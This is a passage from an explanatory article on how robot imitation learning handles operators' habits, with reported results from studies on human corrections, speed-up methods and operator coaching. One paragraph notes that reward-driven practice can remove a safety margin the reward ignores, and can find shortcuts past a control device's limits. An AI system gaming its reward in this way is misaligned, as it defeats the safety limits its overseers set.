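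An engineer has to choose Δ by hand, and too large a value can make the policy worse than ordinary cloning. The method also assumes that all operators have the same goal and that one way of reaching it is enough. If operators pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy will probably keep only one of those routes.

The method is well suited to removing errors around a shared aim, such as a missed puck. But a habit is already simple and consistent, so the method will probably produce a cleaner version of it. For example, if every demonstration passes the post at 10 cm and Δ is 4 cm, any distance from 6 to 14 cm fits all the sets equally well, so the loss is no lower at 6 cm than at 10 cm.

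### Letting the robot try for itself

After imitation, a robot can practise by reinforcement learning, which favours dropping any habit that slows the task. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.99. Finishing in 100 steps is then worth 0.37, and finishing in 120 steps is worth 0.30, so a robot that drops a 20-step detour gains about a fifth. If the habit is a particular wrist angle that adds no delay, the robot earns the same reward with or without it, so practice does not favour dropping it.

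Practice can also remove behavior that serves a purpose the reward leaves out. Passing the post at 10 cm makes the path slightly longer than passing at 6 cm, so practice would reduce the clearance even if the operator had meant the extra 4 cm as a safety margin. The method that finds shortcuts past the limits of a control device has the same problem.

People can supply some of what the reward lacks by stepping in to correct the robot. Several systems combine reinforcement learning with human corrections, including RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence used to train its π*0.6 model in 2025. Corrections also work with imitation learning alone. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built motorised leader arms that follow the robot's movements while it works by itself. The operator takes control by touching a grip, and when they let go, the robot continues from where they left it.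 After each round of 25 attempts, the researchers add the steps that the operator controlled to the training data and retrain the policy from its original starting point.

They tested this on eight tasks, two of them simulated, including hanging up a mug, packing books and making breakfast. The starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 more demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, while adding corrections from 100 attempts raised it to 93.9%. In the book task, successes rose from 3 in 25 attempts to 13 with more demonstrations and to 23 with corrections. Operators spent 72% less time in control in the fourth round than in the first, though they still had to watch every attempt.

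Training a policy on the robot's own steps, including its mistakes, can make it much less successful. In a simulated task of moving strawberries, a policy that learned only from the original demonstrations and the operator-controlled steps succeeded 92.8% of the time, while one that also learned from the robot's own steps succeeded 10.8% of the time. In a simulated fridge task, adding the robot's own steps made little difference, lowering the success rate from 90.0% to 88.0%.

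In a smaller study, three operators with different amounts of experience each corrected a robot over three rounds of hanging up a mug. They were in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the first round, and for 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7% of all three rounds combined. If the rounds were about equally long, the later two averaged roughly 10%, 13% and 14%, so the second operator, who had intervened about twice as much as the others in the first round, later intervened about as much as they did.

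Taking over requires effort, so a takeover is better evidence of the operator's intent than a movement in an ordinary demonstration. The operator saw what the robot was about to do and acted to change it. But nobody takes over to correct a harmless habit, so the habit stays. The correction also reflects the operator's own pace and angle of approach, and an operator might take over only because the robot does something in an unfamiliar way. Ai and colleagues measured how often and how long people intervened, but not whether the three operators' robots ended up with different styles.

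### Running the movement faster

Pace is the easiest habit to remove, because a program can change the timing of a recording without knowing what the person meant. The action rate model evens out speeds this way, and other methods make the robot faster than its operators. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* describes three of them. DemoSpeedup removes some of the recorded steps before training, more in some parts of the movement than in others. SAIL mainly changes how the policy runs, by keeping successive predictions consistent, varying the speed as it goes and allowing for delays. SpeedAug starts from demonstrations at several speeds and then uses reinforcement learning to adapt the policy.

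The same paper introduces ParcelStow, a simulated task that tests whether a policy keeps its expert's performance as the time available shrinks. A humanoid robot picks up a small parcel, turns it on its side and slides it into a slot with 10 mm of clearance on each side. A scripted expert performed 300 demonstrations in which the movements after the grasp ran at half to twice the normal speed, while the grasp always took the same time. A policy that predicts action chunks was then trained on the 297 demonstrations that succeeded.

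At normal speed, the expert and the policy both succeeded in all 100 attempts. At double speed, the expert succeeded in 84 and the policy in 53, even though double speed was within the range of the demonstrations. For two more policies, which differed only in their random starting weights, success rates fell by 34 and 48 percentage points between normal and double speed, compared with 16 for the expert.

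Of the policy's 47 failures, 35 were misaligned insertions at the slot, but part of the cause was the earlier grasp. In a separate test, one shared controller took over after the grasp, so the hand moved the same way whether the policy or the expert had picked up the parcel. Attempts succeeded 64% of the time after the policy's grasps and 95% after the expert's, although the policy never lost the parcel while turning or carrying it. The policy had learned a slightly different grip, which did no harm at normal speed.

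A habit that is harmless in some conditions may cause problems in others. An operator who holds a parcel near one end may never drop it at their own pace, so the problem may appear only when the robot moves at a different speed. Retiming the demonstration to run faster won't correct the grip by itself, because the robot still makes the same movements.

### Coaching the operator

Coaching can change a habit before anyone records it. Coloured lights and vibrating handles have helped people match an established style or stay within a robot's limits. Narayanan and colleagues instead gave written advice after each recording.

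Their system uses a vision model to estimate, from one frame every 2.5 seconds, how far the task has progressed. Another program calculates how often the robot is near its limits, how jerky its motion is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how much of the time the robot is nearly still. A language model then combines the results into advice about what went wrong, when, and what to change. For example, after several failed handovers between the robot's two hands, it advised the operator to grasp the object at its very edge to leave room for the other hand.

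On 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of the 72 successes. It took 43 seconds to assess a recording, compared with 15 seconds for a human expert, but starting the analysis during the recording cut the operator's wait to 20 seconds.

Three beginners then tried the system. On the handover task, the one who received advice succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, and the two who received none succeeded in 67% and 53%. With only three people, the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than the advice. The person with advice also had a higher average quality score, 9.4 out of 10 compared with 8.2 and 5.6, but the system that gave the advice also produced the scores. Narayanan and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these recordings, so it is unknown whether the advice would have improved a robot's performance.

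The system evaluates each beginner against expert recordings, which also set its limits for jerk and stillness. An operator who follows the advice will move more like the experts, including in ways that don't matter to the task. The advice could also discourage a pause that the operator had a reason for, because the system doesn't ask operators why they moved as they did. A human coach who saw someone pass the post at 10 cm could ask, and the answer would show whether the distance was a safety margin or a habit more directly than any of the measurements above.
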